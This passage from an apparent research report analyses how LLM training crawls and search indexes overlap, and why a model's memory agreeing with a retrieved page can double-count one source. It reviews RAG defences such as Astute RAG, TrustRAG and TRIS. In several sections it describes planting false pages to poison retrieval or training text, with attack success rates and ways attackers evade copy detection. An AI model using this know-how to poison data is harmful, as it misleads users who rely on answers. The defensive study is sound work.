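Bing's lower share, 13.6% against 20.9% in Common Crawl, does not show that Bing filters such sites out. The Common Crawl share had been rising since late 2022, when it was 2.0%, and the Bing sample is up to a year older. The Bing sample also covers only how-to questions. Both samples leave out sites with fewer than 15 suitable pages. He and Govindan regard both percentages as minimums, because their detector misses text from the newest models.

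In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found a similar level among the sources cited in AI answers. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a different detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

Machine-written text is therefore common in both training crawls and search results, but these percentages do not measure how many pages the two share. Two collections could each be 15% machine-written without having a page in common. Machine-written pages may still increase the overlap in claims, because a language model can repeat claims from its training text in a page with a new address and new wording.

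### Different citations from similar indexes

AI search services cite very different pages, which might suggest that they search different parts of the web. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) put 15 commercial questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on 6 June 2026. The answers cited 528 different addresses. Of these, 96.4% appeared in only one service's answers, as did 89.0% of the domains. For a typical question, the Jaccard similarity between two services' citations was less than 1%.

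The sample is tiny, and all the questions were about one type of software. Even a perfect measurement of this kind could not reveal how much the indexes share, because each answer shows only a few of the pages the service could have used. Suppose two services search the same index, which has 1,000 relevant pages, and each cites 10 of them at random. The chance that they cite no page in common is about 0.99^10, or 90%. In Tannenbaum's data, 84.9% of the comparisons between two services had no page in common.

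Real services do not choose pages at random, but their choices change quickly. On average, 67.0% of the pages a service cited for a question changed from 5 to 6 June. Two-thirds of an index is very unlikely to have changed overnight. Chen and Koudas found even greater variation when they asked ChatGPT the same question twice in one day.

Services that draw on the same index can also produce different lists. *Only 12% of AI Cited URLs Rank in Google’s Top 10*, a study by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, compared citations from five AI services with Bing's first ten results for the same prompts. Copilot, which uses Bing's results, had the highest overlap, at only 16.6%.

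The same gap existed between ordinary search engines. *On Low Overlap Among Search Results of Academic Search Engines* (Mitra and Awekar, 2017) notes that by 2005 the major engines each indexed more than 60% of the web, yet their results overlapped by only about 11%. Shared citations set a minimum for the overlap, since a page that two services both cite must be available to both, but a page that only one cites may still be available to the other.

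Citations are more useful for weighting the overlap. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), 200 domains received 32.6% of all citations. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) found that 3,863 of 21,033 domains received 80% of the citations in its largest dataset, and that Wikipedia ranked first in 11 of 12 languages. A citation-weighted overlap would therefore depend heavily on how well the training crawl covers a few thousand sites.

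That could raise or lower the figure. Wikipedia would raise it because developers can easily obtain the full text, but Common Crawl holds only a small part of the largest video and shopping sites, which would lower it. The figure also depends on the service. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that the most-cited domain received 3.1% of citations on DeepSeek and 20.0% on Wenxin, and that Chinese services rarely cited the English-language sites in the comparison, apart from technical ones such as GitHub.

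### When a page can be in both

Two collections can share a page without any model meeting it twice, because the dates also have to fit. A page can reach a model through both memory and search only if events happen in this order:

published ≤ crawled for training ≤ training cutoff < model released ≤ question asked < page leaves the search index

The search engine must also have indexed the page by the time the user asks the question. This invented calendar for the Ostrel page assumes that the page passes the training filters and that the model retains its content.

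| Date | Event | How the page can reach an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2026 | Somebody publishes the page | It can't yet |
| 12 January 2026 | A search engine indexes it | Search |
| 20 February 2026 | An archive's crawler fetches it | Search |
| 31 March 2026 | Training cutoff for a new model | Search |
| 1 October 2026 | The developer releases the model | Search and the new model's memory |
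| 15 November 2026 | A shopper asks about the frame | Search and the new model's memory |
| 1 March 2027 | The page goes offline and leaves the index | The new model's memory |

For almost nine months, the page is available only through search. On 15 November, shoppers using the new model can also get it from the model's memory, but those using an older model still need search. An engineer comparing memory with search therefore needs to know the particular model's cutoff as well as the page's age.

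A page published before the cutoff date can still be missing from the archive. If the cutoff had been 31 January, the page would have been online for three weeks, but the archive would not yet have fetched it. According to Paris and colleagues, Common Crawl's schedule has varied between one crawl every two weeks and gaps of one to two months, so 12 consecutive crawls have taken anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1 years. Each crawl also fetches only some of the eligible pages, so several crawls may pass before one includes a given page.

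Pages also disappear after a crawl. The survival rate for German university sites implies that half of the pages are gone after 2.2 years. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* cites an older, smaller study in which only 40% of pages were still accessible after one year. The older a training crawl is, the fewer of its pages a search can still return, although copies may survive at other addresses.

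Web pages are often hard to date. The Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English-language pages from 49 Common Crawl snapshots, covering January 2021 to July 2026, and only about 10% to 15% of the pages in each snapshot had a publication date in their code. An archive record proves that a page existed by the day it was crawled. The clearest case of a page outside a model's training data is one that definitely appeared after the model's cutoff, though the model may have trained on an older text that the page copies.

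### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a check of whether the pages that AI services cite are in Common Crawl or an open training corpus. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* analysed 167,551 citation records, and warns that citations alone cannot establish what a model trained on. The nearest attempt, described on Common Crawl's blog, is by Metehan Yesilyurt, a search marketing consultant who used Common Crawl's map of links between domains to investigate why AI systems recommend certain domains so often. A well-connected domain may have many pages in the archive, but the map does not show whether a particular cited page is one of them.

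The test would be a modern version of Bharat and Broder's method, and one half of it would be easier than theirs. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses in each snapshot, so checking a page there requires no special query. The measurement could go as follows:

1. Collect the pages that an AI service retrieves and cites for a broad set of questions, and record the date and the model's training cutoff.
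2. Put the addresses in a standard form and look them up in every Common Crawl snapshot from before the cutoff.
3. Search an open corpus, such as Dolma 3 or FineWeb, for the same addresses, to see how many pages survive the filters.
4. Search that corpus for near-copies of each page, and then for its main claim in other words.
5. Repeat all this for pages that first appeared after the cutoff. The address lookups should find nothing, and any matches would reveal mistakes.

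The sample does not need to be large. If 10% of cited pages were in the archive, a random sample of 1,000 pages would estimate that share to within about 1.9 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Pages cited for the same question resemble one another, so a real study would need a somewhat larger sample. The 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited in Chen and Koudas's replay would be more than enough.

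Finding a page in Common Crawl would show that a developer could have trained on it, but would not show that a given model did. This check would also cover only public crawls. A company that trains on pages fetched by its own search crawler, as Google can, might have an overlap close to 100% before filtering, but outsiders cannot verify this.

### Ranges for each unit

Each range below gives the share of a search index that is also in Common Crawl or a corpus built from it. The row for filtered pages uses the rough estimate that 14% of English pages pass the filters behind Dolma 3, and assumes that pages in the search index pass no more often than other pages. They may well pass more often, since search engines and training filters are both meant to avoid low-quality text.

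| Unit | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, in one snapshot | 3–4% | Measured in 2022 |
| Most popular pages, in one snapshot | 10–14% | Measured in 2022 |
| Pages weighted by how often searches return them, in one snapshot | 4–14% | Inferred from the two more popular groups |
| Pages, in a pool of between two and about 70 snapshots | 6–40% | Inferred; the low end follows from the 2022 counts |
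| English pages left after filtering such a pool | 1–6% | Inferred |
| Websites, in one snapshot | 42–43%, or 71% for those with the most popular pages | Measured in 2022; refusals may have lowered it since |
| Pages with a near-copy in one snapshot | From 3–4% for text with no copies to about 20% for text at five addresses | Inferred |
| Claims | From almost none for new, obscure claims to almost all for well-known facts | Inferred |

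## Why agreement between memory and retrieved text can count one source twice

An engineer reads on a web page that the Ostrel's frame is titanium, and a new model gives the same answer from memory. How much this match should raise the engineer's confidence depends on what the model would have answered if the frame were steel.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The rule works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

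new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

### Two independent reports

The numbers in this example are invented. Few umbrellas have titanium frames, so the engineer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that this one does. A page that calls the frame titanium is eight times as likely to turn up if the frame is titanium than if it isn't. Finding the page therefore multiplies the odds by 8, raising them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

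Now take a model that never trained on this page or a copy of it. Let m1 be the chance that it says "titanium" from memory if the frame is titanium, and m0 the chance that it does so if the frame is steel. With m1 = 0.8 and m0 = 0.1, memory has a ratio of 8 too. If the two reports are independent, the engineer can multiply their ratios:

1/4 × 8 × 8 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%.

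Independent reports may still agree often. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines two students who each answer five-sixths of their exam questions correctly. Even if neither copies, they must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right. The calculation requires only that, given the truth about the frame, the page gives no further clue to what the model will recall.

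Independence by itself also adds no evidence. If m1 and m0 were equal, memory would have a ratio of 1 even if it had formed independently of the retrieved text. *Value of independence between experts* argues more generally that linking independence to reliability requires a further claim about how the sources reason.

### A memory that may repeat the page

Let s be the chance that the model's memory repeats the page's claim because the model trained on the page or a copy. Otherwise, with chance 1 − s, memory forms independently as before. Given the page, memory's ratio becomes:

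[s + (1 − s)m1] / [s + (1 − s)m0]

| Chance of repeating the page (s) | Memory agrees if the claim is true | Memory agrees if it is false | Memory's ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 28% | 3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 55% | 1.64 | 77% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 67% |

When s is 1, the final probability is 67%, the same as from the page alone. An engineer who still multiplied the two ratios would be 94% confident based on one page.

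Agreement loses most of its value as evidence while s is still small. Raising s from 0 to 0.2 barely changes how often memory agrees with a true claim but nearly triples how often it agrees with a false one. At s = 0.2, 20 of every 28 agreements on a false claim are repeats of the page, compared with 20 of every 84 on a true claim.

Disagreement keeps its value. A memory that fails to assert the page's claim cannot have repeated it, so s cancels out:

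(1 − s)(1 − m1) / [(1 − s)(1 − m0)] = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

For any s below 1, the probability of titanium drops from 67% to 31%. So a conflict between memory and a page can be informative even when a match would not be.

The starting numbers suit a subject with fairly good coverage. For something as obscure as the Ostrel, a model that had never trained on the page would rarely say "titanium", whatever the frame was made of. If m1 is 0.05 and m0 is 0.01, independent agreement would have a ratio of 5, but a copying chance of only 0.05 cuts it to 1.64, the same as a copying chance of 0.5 in the main example. The effect of copying depends on how s compares with m0, because even rare copying can be more common than independent mistakes. If the model could have learned the claim only from this page, m1 and m0 are both zero, and the match is no evidence for the claim at any s.

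### When false claims are more likely to be copied

A single s assumes that the page's claim is equally likely to end up in memory whether it is true or false. Someone who plants a false claim may post it on dozens of sites in different words, while a manufacturer may state a true one once, on a product page. Writing s_T for the copying chance of a true claim and s_F for that of a false one gives:

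[s_T + (1 − s_T)m1] / [s_F + (1 − s_F)m0]

With m1 and m0 back at 0.8 and 0.1, s_T at 0.2 and s_F at 0.9, the ratio is 0.84/0.91, or 0.92. Agreement now counts slightly against the claim, lowering its probability from 67% to 65%. This requires an extreme campaign, since with s_T at 0.2 the ratio stays above 1 until s_F passes 0.82. The more common danger is a match that supports the claim much less than it seems to.

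The model is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for a commercial system. It keeps the page's own ratio at 8, though that ratio should also fall if planted pages are common. It also leaves out how a language model's memory can affect what its search finds.

### Why an average overlap is the wrong input

Measured overlap, such as the few per cent of a search index's pages that one Common Crawl snapshot contains, is an unreliable estimate of s. It does not account for copies at other addresses or for the chance that a model remembers what it trained on. It is also an average over pages that nobody selected to mislead a model.

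Suppose there are 300 claims like the Ostrel's, each on a page that a search returned. Of these, 200 are true, which matches the odds of 2 to 1 after reading the page, 50 are honest mistakes, and 50 are planted. If the chance of copying is 0.05 for the true claims and honest mistakes, and 0.9 for the planted claims, the average over all 300 is about 0.19.

Putting that average into the formula gives a ratio of 3.1 and a final probability of 86%, which are both too high. Memory agrees with about 162 of the true claims, 7 of the honest mistakes and 46 of the planted claims. So 162 of those 215 claims are true, or 75%, and the correct ratio is about 1.5. The average gives the wrong result because it applies part of the planted pages' high copying chance to true claims, although every planted claim is false.

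The publisher of a planted page can choose its site, wording, number of copies and subject with training crawlers in mind, so the average is a poor guide to such a page. But if every version of the claim appeared after the model's training cutoff, s is zero regardless of those choices.

### Several copied pages

A search usually returns several pages, and these may depend on one another as well as on the model's training text. A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent sources they are worth. Suppose n measurements each have variance v, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. Their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of k independent measurements has variance v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

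k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between pages (ρ) | 5 pages | 26 pages | Limit, however many pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 26 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average in Chen and Koudas's replay. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, those 26 pages would provide less evidence than two independent pages.

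As an approximation, the engineer can raise one page's ratio to the power k. Five independent pages with a ratio of 8 would have a combined ratio of 8^5, or 32,768. If the pages have a correlation of 0.5, k is 5/3 and the combined ratio is 8^(5/3), or 32, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 8:1 (89%). If the model's memory also agrees, and its correlation with the pages is also 0.5, counting it as a sixth source raises k from 1.67 to 1.71 and multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

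The formula gives every page the same weight. If four of the five pages are copies and the fifth is independent, the average correlation is 0.6 and the formula gives 1.5 sources. An engineer who could identify the copies would count those four pages as one source, for a total of two, so identifying copies is better than discounting all pages equally.

A correlation also doesn't show how the dependence arose. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) describe someone who asks two friends whether there will be a thunderstorm. The friends may agree because they heard the same radio forecast, because they talked to each other, or because their similar backgrounds lead them to think alike. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, but each requires a different calculation. The paper cites experiments in which people failed to appreciate how redundant shared evidence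 is, though they seemed to judge shared backgrounds more accurately.

Writers who all rely on one source don't add evidence beyond that source, even if each judges it carefully and separately. *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) shows that a majority of equally competent experts who judge independently can still fail to settle a question if they all rely on the same source of evidence. Twenty reviewers might each read the Ostrel's press release carefully and report it accurately. Their agreement would be excellent evidence of the press release's contents, but no better evidence about the frame than the press release itself.

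### Experts who repeat one another

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore as reliable as the guru, but learning that a thousand of them agree adds nothing to learning what the guru thinks. Similarly, a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically is no more credible than the same rumour heard from one of them.

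Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios. Let X be the first expert, Y the second and H the claim. Y's agreement adds support only if:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

For a blind follower, both sides equal 1. The agreement is also worthless if Y follows X only some of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong. If Y follows X 40% of the time in both cases, both sides are 0.4 and the ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The same applies to a model that remembers 40% of the obscure claims it trains on, whether true or false, and gives no answer about the rest.

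Goldman's condition is met if Y reached the belief without X, like a second eyewitness, or if Y listened to X's reasons, looked for flaws and found none. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when we don't know how the experts reached their belief, we could treat them as independent until there is evidence of a link. Goldman rejects this default because people in one field are so often influenced by the same third person. The web gives at least as much reason for caution because so much of it consists of copies.

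David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alexandra (2014) explains the argument in a review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*. Followers choose whom to follow, and some are good at telling who knows the subject, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. If most climate scientists accept a few colleagues' findings without redoing the work, their acceptance still carries weight, because they could have recognised and rejected poor work.

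The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a follower with meta-expertise is more likely to adopt a true belief than a false one, so s_T is higher than s_F and Goldman's condition holds. Coady argues that this can happen even when the follower never examines the particular claim. Whether it does happen is an empirical question about the followers, and we can infer little about websites that reprint product descriptions from the answer for climate scientists.

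Barnett offers a test that covers both positions, which is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. If a student, Chad, always copies his classmate Beth, his answer adds nothing to hers. If he copies her only after checking that she is good at logic, an observer who doesn't know the result of the check learns from his agreement that she passed. But if the observer already knows that she passed, the copied answer adds nothing, because the only useful information it carried was the result of the check.

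This test also detects dependence between sources that haven't copied each other. Barnett imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chickens by the same 90% reliable method, which nobody ever misapplies. They have never met, but their unanimous verdict on a chicken warrants only 90% confidence, the same as one person's. Two review sites that asked the same chatbot the Ostrel question and published its reply would be dependent in a similar way, even if neither had seen the other.

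### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Database researchers have tried to detect copying from the contents of the sources alone. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false report that spread across many websites. A program that accepts the most common answer would have trouble with such a story.

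Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), look for shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often give the same true answer, since there is only one, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual error by chance. Let ε be the chance that a source is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers and c the share of its answers that a copier copies. The chance that two sources give the same wrong answer is:

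- ε²/n if they are independent
- cε + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies from the other

The table uses the settings from the paper's test on real data, with ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8.

| Two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

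If the probability of copying starts at an assumed 20%, one shared error raises it to 99%, while five shared true answers would raise it only to about 38%.

Spotting a shared error requires knowing the truth, which is what Dong and colleagues' program is meant to find. The program therefore estimates which sources copy, discounts their votes, picks the most likely answers, and uses those answers to estimate the copying again. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. The discount depends on how likely copying is. In one example, three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, so together they count as 2.08 votes.

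The researchers tested the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores. They checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. The most common list was correct for 71% of them. Accounting for copying raised this to 83%, and also accounting for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%. Weighting stores by accuracy but ignoring copying reached only 79%. In simulations where copying was widespread, that approach did worse than choosing the most common answer, because widely copied sources looked accurate.

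Dong and colleagues' idea offers a way to check the Ostrel page, although they did not study language models. Suppose the page also gets the designer's name and the launch year wrong. If the model repeats both errors with its search tool off, it very probably trained on the page or on something that shares its origin. The errors have to be unusual, since many writers make the obvious mistakes independently. Finding no shared errors proves little, because a model may retain the titanium claim but not the rest of the page.

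Copying can also go from a model to a web page. If somebody used a language model to write the page, its claim may have come from the model's memory. Dong and colleagues note that the answers two sources give at one moment do not show which one copied the other.

A careful attacker can defeat this kind of detection. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 attackers who copied everything from one another could not change any true answer. Six were enough when they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when they copied 80% and the source they copied from was otherwise perfectly accurate. A site that publishes reliable umbrella reviews but plants one false sentence would be similar.

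### Whether filters and averaging give memory its own judgement

The main objection to treating a model's memory as an echo of its sources is that training does more than copy them. Developers filter the pages, and the model then combines claims from many of them. If these steps favour true claims, the model is more like Coady's discerning scientist than Goldman's follower.

In the formula, a filter that favours truth makes s_T larger than s_F. For agreement to be worth as much as independent agreement, the gap has to satisfy:

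s_T / s_F = m1(1 − m0) / [m0(1 − m1)]

With m1 = 0.8 and m0 = 0.1, this comes to 36, so a page with a true claim would have to be 36 times as likely to leave it in memory as a page with a false one. Smaller advantages hardly help. If both copying chances start at 0.2 and a filter doubles the one for true claims, memory's ratio rises only from 3 to 3.1. If a perfect filter reduced s_F to zero, copying would strengthen the evidence, raising the ratio above 8, and to 10 when s_T is 1. Dependence therefore doesn't always weaken evidence, as both Barnett and Pilditch et al. stress.

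Known training filters fall far short of this. The ones Graf and colleagues tested do not check facts, so there is little reason to expect a large gap between s_T and s_F.

People filter rumours under conditions that a training pipeline lacks. Coady argues that rumours tend to become more credible as they spread, because people drop the implausible ones. Alexandra objects that a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible, though he accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. Colleagues have something to lose by being wrong, some of them know the facts, and they learn whom to trust. A quality classifier that scores the Ostrel page has no information about the frame to check the claim against.

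The stronger part of the objection is about averaging. Suppose three people independently write pages about the Ostrel, each with a five-sixths chance of naming the right metal, steel or titanium. A model trains on all three pages and remembers the majority answer. A search then returns one of the pages, which gives the metal as titanium. If the page is right, memory matches it unless both other pages are wrong, so the chance of a match is 35/36. If the page is wrong, memory matches it when at least one other page is also wrong, so the chance is 11/36. A match is therefore 35/11, or about 3.2, times as likely when the page is right as when it is wrong.

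So the match provides some information, but less than one more independent page, which would have a ratio of 5. With eleven independent pages instead of three, the ratio is about 65, because the retrieved page supplies only one of many votes. Memory can therefore be a good check on a claim about a famous film. Real models do not count votes this neatly, but in Churina and colleagues' experiments the balance of true and false statements affected which answer a model gave.

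The model's agreement is useful only because it reflects pages the engineer has not read. If the other two pages copied the one that the search returned, the model's memory would have matched it whatever the frame was made of, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. If the search returns all three, the engineer can work out the majority without asking the model. Barnett describes a student who always adopts the most popular answer among three friends. She may well be the most reliable of the four, but her answer adds no information for someone who has already heard from the three friends.

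## What models and retrieval defences do when memory and documents agree

Most experiments on model memory and retrieved text make the two conflict, because a conflict shows which one the model follows. When they agree, the answer is the same whichever one produced it. The evidence about agreement is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from cases that conflict studies set aside and from defences that treat a match as a good sign.

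### When a page contradicts what the model knows

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then supplied three passages with each question. The correct passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones. The table shows how often each model, given the passages, failed a question that it had answered correctly from memory.

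| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two correct, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One correct, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Both models lost more than half of their correct answers when given three false passages, but they also lost over a third when all the passages were supposed to be correct. For GPT-4o, the difference between the top and bottom rows is only 14 questions out of 74. A search program picked the correct passages, and some may not have contained the answer.

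The tone of the wrong answers changed more. Yigit-Sert scored each answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). GPT-4o's wrong answers were more assertive with three false passages than with three correct ones, averaging 1.61 points higher. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with correct passages must have averaged below 0.4, so at least 60% of them were hedged. The sample is small, though, and both models are old.

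The 26 questions that GPT-4o got wrong from memory are more interesting for double counting, because on some of them a false passage may have repeated a misconception the model had already learned. Yigit-Sert left them out of the comparison to isolate the effect of the documents.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled test, GRACE, which keeps each question the same and changes the supplied facts, taken from the public database Wikidata. Given false facts on questions it could answer correctly by itself, Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of cases, gave the right one in 12.0%, and declined to answer in the rest. So the model often avoided the false answer when it conflicted with memory, but without giving the true one. If its memory had already matched the false facts, the model would presumably have had less reason to decline.

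Some methods try to measure the conflict between a model's memory and a document. AdaCAD compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without the document, and relies more on the document when the two differ more. Pham Van and Tran found that when the model was given false facts, this difference averaged 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong. The measure therefore detects disagreement, but not which side is wrong. A small difference could mean that both are right or that both repeat the same error.

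*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that one helpful document among ten made a model's confidence closely match its accuracy, while ten unhelpful ones made the match worse. Because these results depend on the helpful document being correct, they do not show how confident a model would be if its memory and the document shared a mistake.

### How often both answers are wrong

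Some figures in Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, give a rough limit on misleading agreement. The researchers collected 1,042 questions with ten passages each from Google Search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly from memory and 55.5% with the passages. On 19.2% of the questions, exactly one of its two answers was right, and in 47.4% of those it was the answer from memory. The remaining shares follow:

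both right = 54.5 − 0.474 × 19.2 ≈ 45.4%

both wrong = 100 − 45.4 − 19.2 ≈ 35.4%

Among questions without this kind of conflict, the model got 44% wrong both times (35.4 out of 80.8). This is an upper limit on false agreement, and probably a loose one, since the two wrong answers could differ or be refusals. Counting identical wrong answers would measure false agreement directly, and experiments like this one already produce the data. The count would still include ordinary mistakes and cases where a page happened to match the model's error.

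### Astute RAG's vote for memory

Wang and colleagues designed Astute RAG to cope with poor search results. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes a short passage from memory, or states that it does not know.
2. It puts this passage together with the retrieved ones, labels each as memory or external, and sorts them into groups that agree.
3. It proposes an answer for each group, gives each answer a confidence score, and picks the best-supported one.

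The first step of Astute RAG relies on the assumption that the model's memory is clean. Wang and colleagues describe the model's knowledge as reflecting a "consensus" of its training data and expect it to allow "mutual confirmation" with the retrieved text. In the third step, agreement between the model's knowledge and the retrieved text raises an answer's score. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists confirmation across sources and frequency among the grounds on which Astute RAG selects its answer.

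In one published example, the question is who won the Oscar for best actor in the year *Titanic* was nominated. The model's answer from memory was Jack Nicholson, which is correct. It then found a page that agreed and assigned a confidence of 100% because its memory and a reliable external source were consistent. But the same reasoning would also give a very high score to the claim about the titanium Ostrel if the model had learned it from the page that the search returned.

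The method can recover from a wrong memory when enough other retrieved pages contradict it. In another example, when asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrongly remembered Zachary Levi and grouped that memory with one retrieved page. Four other pages credited Jason Lee, so the model gave Levi a confidence of only 25%. There are probably too few pages about the Ostrel to correct a mistake in the way that pages about a popular film can.

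With Claude, Astute RAG answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.8% for the best rival method, and it chose correctly in about 80% of conflicts. Wang and colleagues also report that 95.0% of its confidence scores were accurate. However, a language model judged each score only against the grouped passages, so full confidence in a falsehood that all the passages shared would count as accurate.

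The labels in the second step do not solve this either. Removing them lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%, and a "memory" label does not identify the pages the memory came from. None of the experiments plants the same claim in both the model's memory and the retrieved pages.

### TrustRAG and its successor TRIS

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter before the model uses its memory. It first divides the retrieved documents into two clusters by similarity and removes a cluster whose documents are suspiciously alike. The model then writes out information from its memory, compares it with the remaining documents, discards those that seem malicious or irrelevant, and chooses between its memory and the documents.

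The second stage matters most when an attacker has added only one document, since there are no near-copies to help identify it. In one such test with the model Mistral-Nemo, ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer to 68% of questions. The first stage alone reduced this to 54%, and both stages together reduced it to 13%. The second stage also compares the documents with one another, so the improvement cannot be attributed to memory alone.

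Like Wang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues describe memory as a consensus of the training data, and they expect it to "even rebut malicious documents". Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker has access to the document collection but not to the training text, so the second stage starts from a memory that the attacker has not altered.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes poisoned training data from its scope. It has three layers. The first groups the documents using a different embedding model from the search program's and keeps the largest group. The second removes documents whose opening words seem designed to match the question. In the third, a language model answers the question from memory and compares each document with that answer. It removes a document only if the two clearly contradict each other and the document doesn't look like a genuine update.

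Against standard attacks on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the first two layers cut the attacker's success rate from 67% to 3%. When the attacker reworded the documents to avoid the second layer, the rate rose to 32%. Adding the memory check cut the rate to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%. The check helped most against documents that look like ordinary text, as a planted web page probably would. Used alone against the standard attack, it left the success rate at 68%, so it needs the other layers.

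The umbrella shows how the third layer depends on what the model remembers:

| What the model remembers | The planted page (titanium) | The manufacturer's page (steel) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | Removed | Kept |
| Nothing about the frame | Kept | Kept |
| Titanium | Kept | Removed, unless it looks like an update |

Bin Munir and colleagues tested the middle row with ten questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The model had no memory of these events, so the memory check made no judgement on any of the questions. It wrongly removed none of the 50 genuine documents, but it also caught none of the 30 planted ones, all of which the other two layers caught. In the bottom row, where the model has learned the planted claim, the check would delete the page that could have corrected the error. The researchers acknowledge that the check is only as reliable as the model's own knowledge,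 but they did not test this case.

Training a model to rely on its memory creates a similar risk. *NOVA* (2026) trains models to fall back on their memory when the retrieved passages contradict it or one another. The paper concedes that memory may be out of date and that one of the contradictory passages may be correct. It aims for cautious confidence rather than the best possible answer. But if a search returned both the steel and the titanium page, a model that had learned "titanium" would give the planted page's answer.

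### Telling the system to distrust documents

Pham Van and Tran compared thirteen methods on GRACE, including Astute RAG, and found none that did well with both true and false documents. They scored each method by its percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the model Qwen3.5, Astute RAG scored 40 with true documents and −8 with false ones. Methods that mainly followed the documents scored between 64 and 72 with true documents, but between −57 and −74 with false ones.

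Their own system lets the user set π, the share of documents expected to be right. It first estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct, using a small classifier trained on data in which a quarter of the documents were right. For answers taken from the documents, it then adjusts the odds:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

Suppose the classifier gives "titanium" from the documents a probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If a user suspects that the web is full of planted pages and sets π to 0.05, the odds fall to about 0.37, a probability of 27%. The system gives an answer only if its probability is above 50%, so it does not answer "titanium".

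But the adjustment applies only to answers that come solely from documents. As the method is described, "titanium" would keep its original probability if it also came from the model's memory, so the user's distrust of the web would not affect a claim that the model had already learned from the web. The classifier also considers whether the sources agree. GRACE's false facts are substitutions the researchers made for the test, so a model's memory should rarely match them. A classifier trained on such data would presumably learn that agreement suggests an answer is correct.

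With Qwen, the system scored 45.3 on GRACE, compared with 29.4 for the best earlier method. But on a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law, where the model's own knowledge was wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0, while a plain prompt scored 11.4. Nobody had planted the errors, but the result shows that a method that consults memory can do worse than a simpler one when the memory is poor.

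### What a word count shows when someone planted the words

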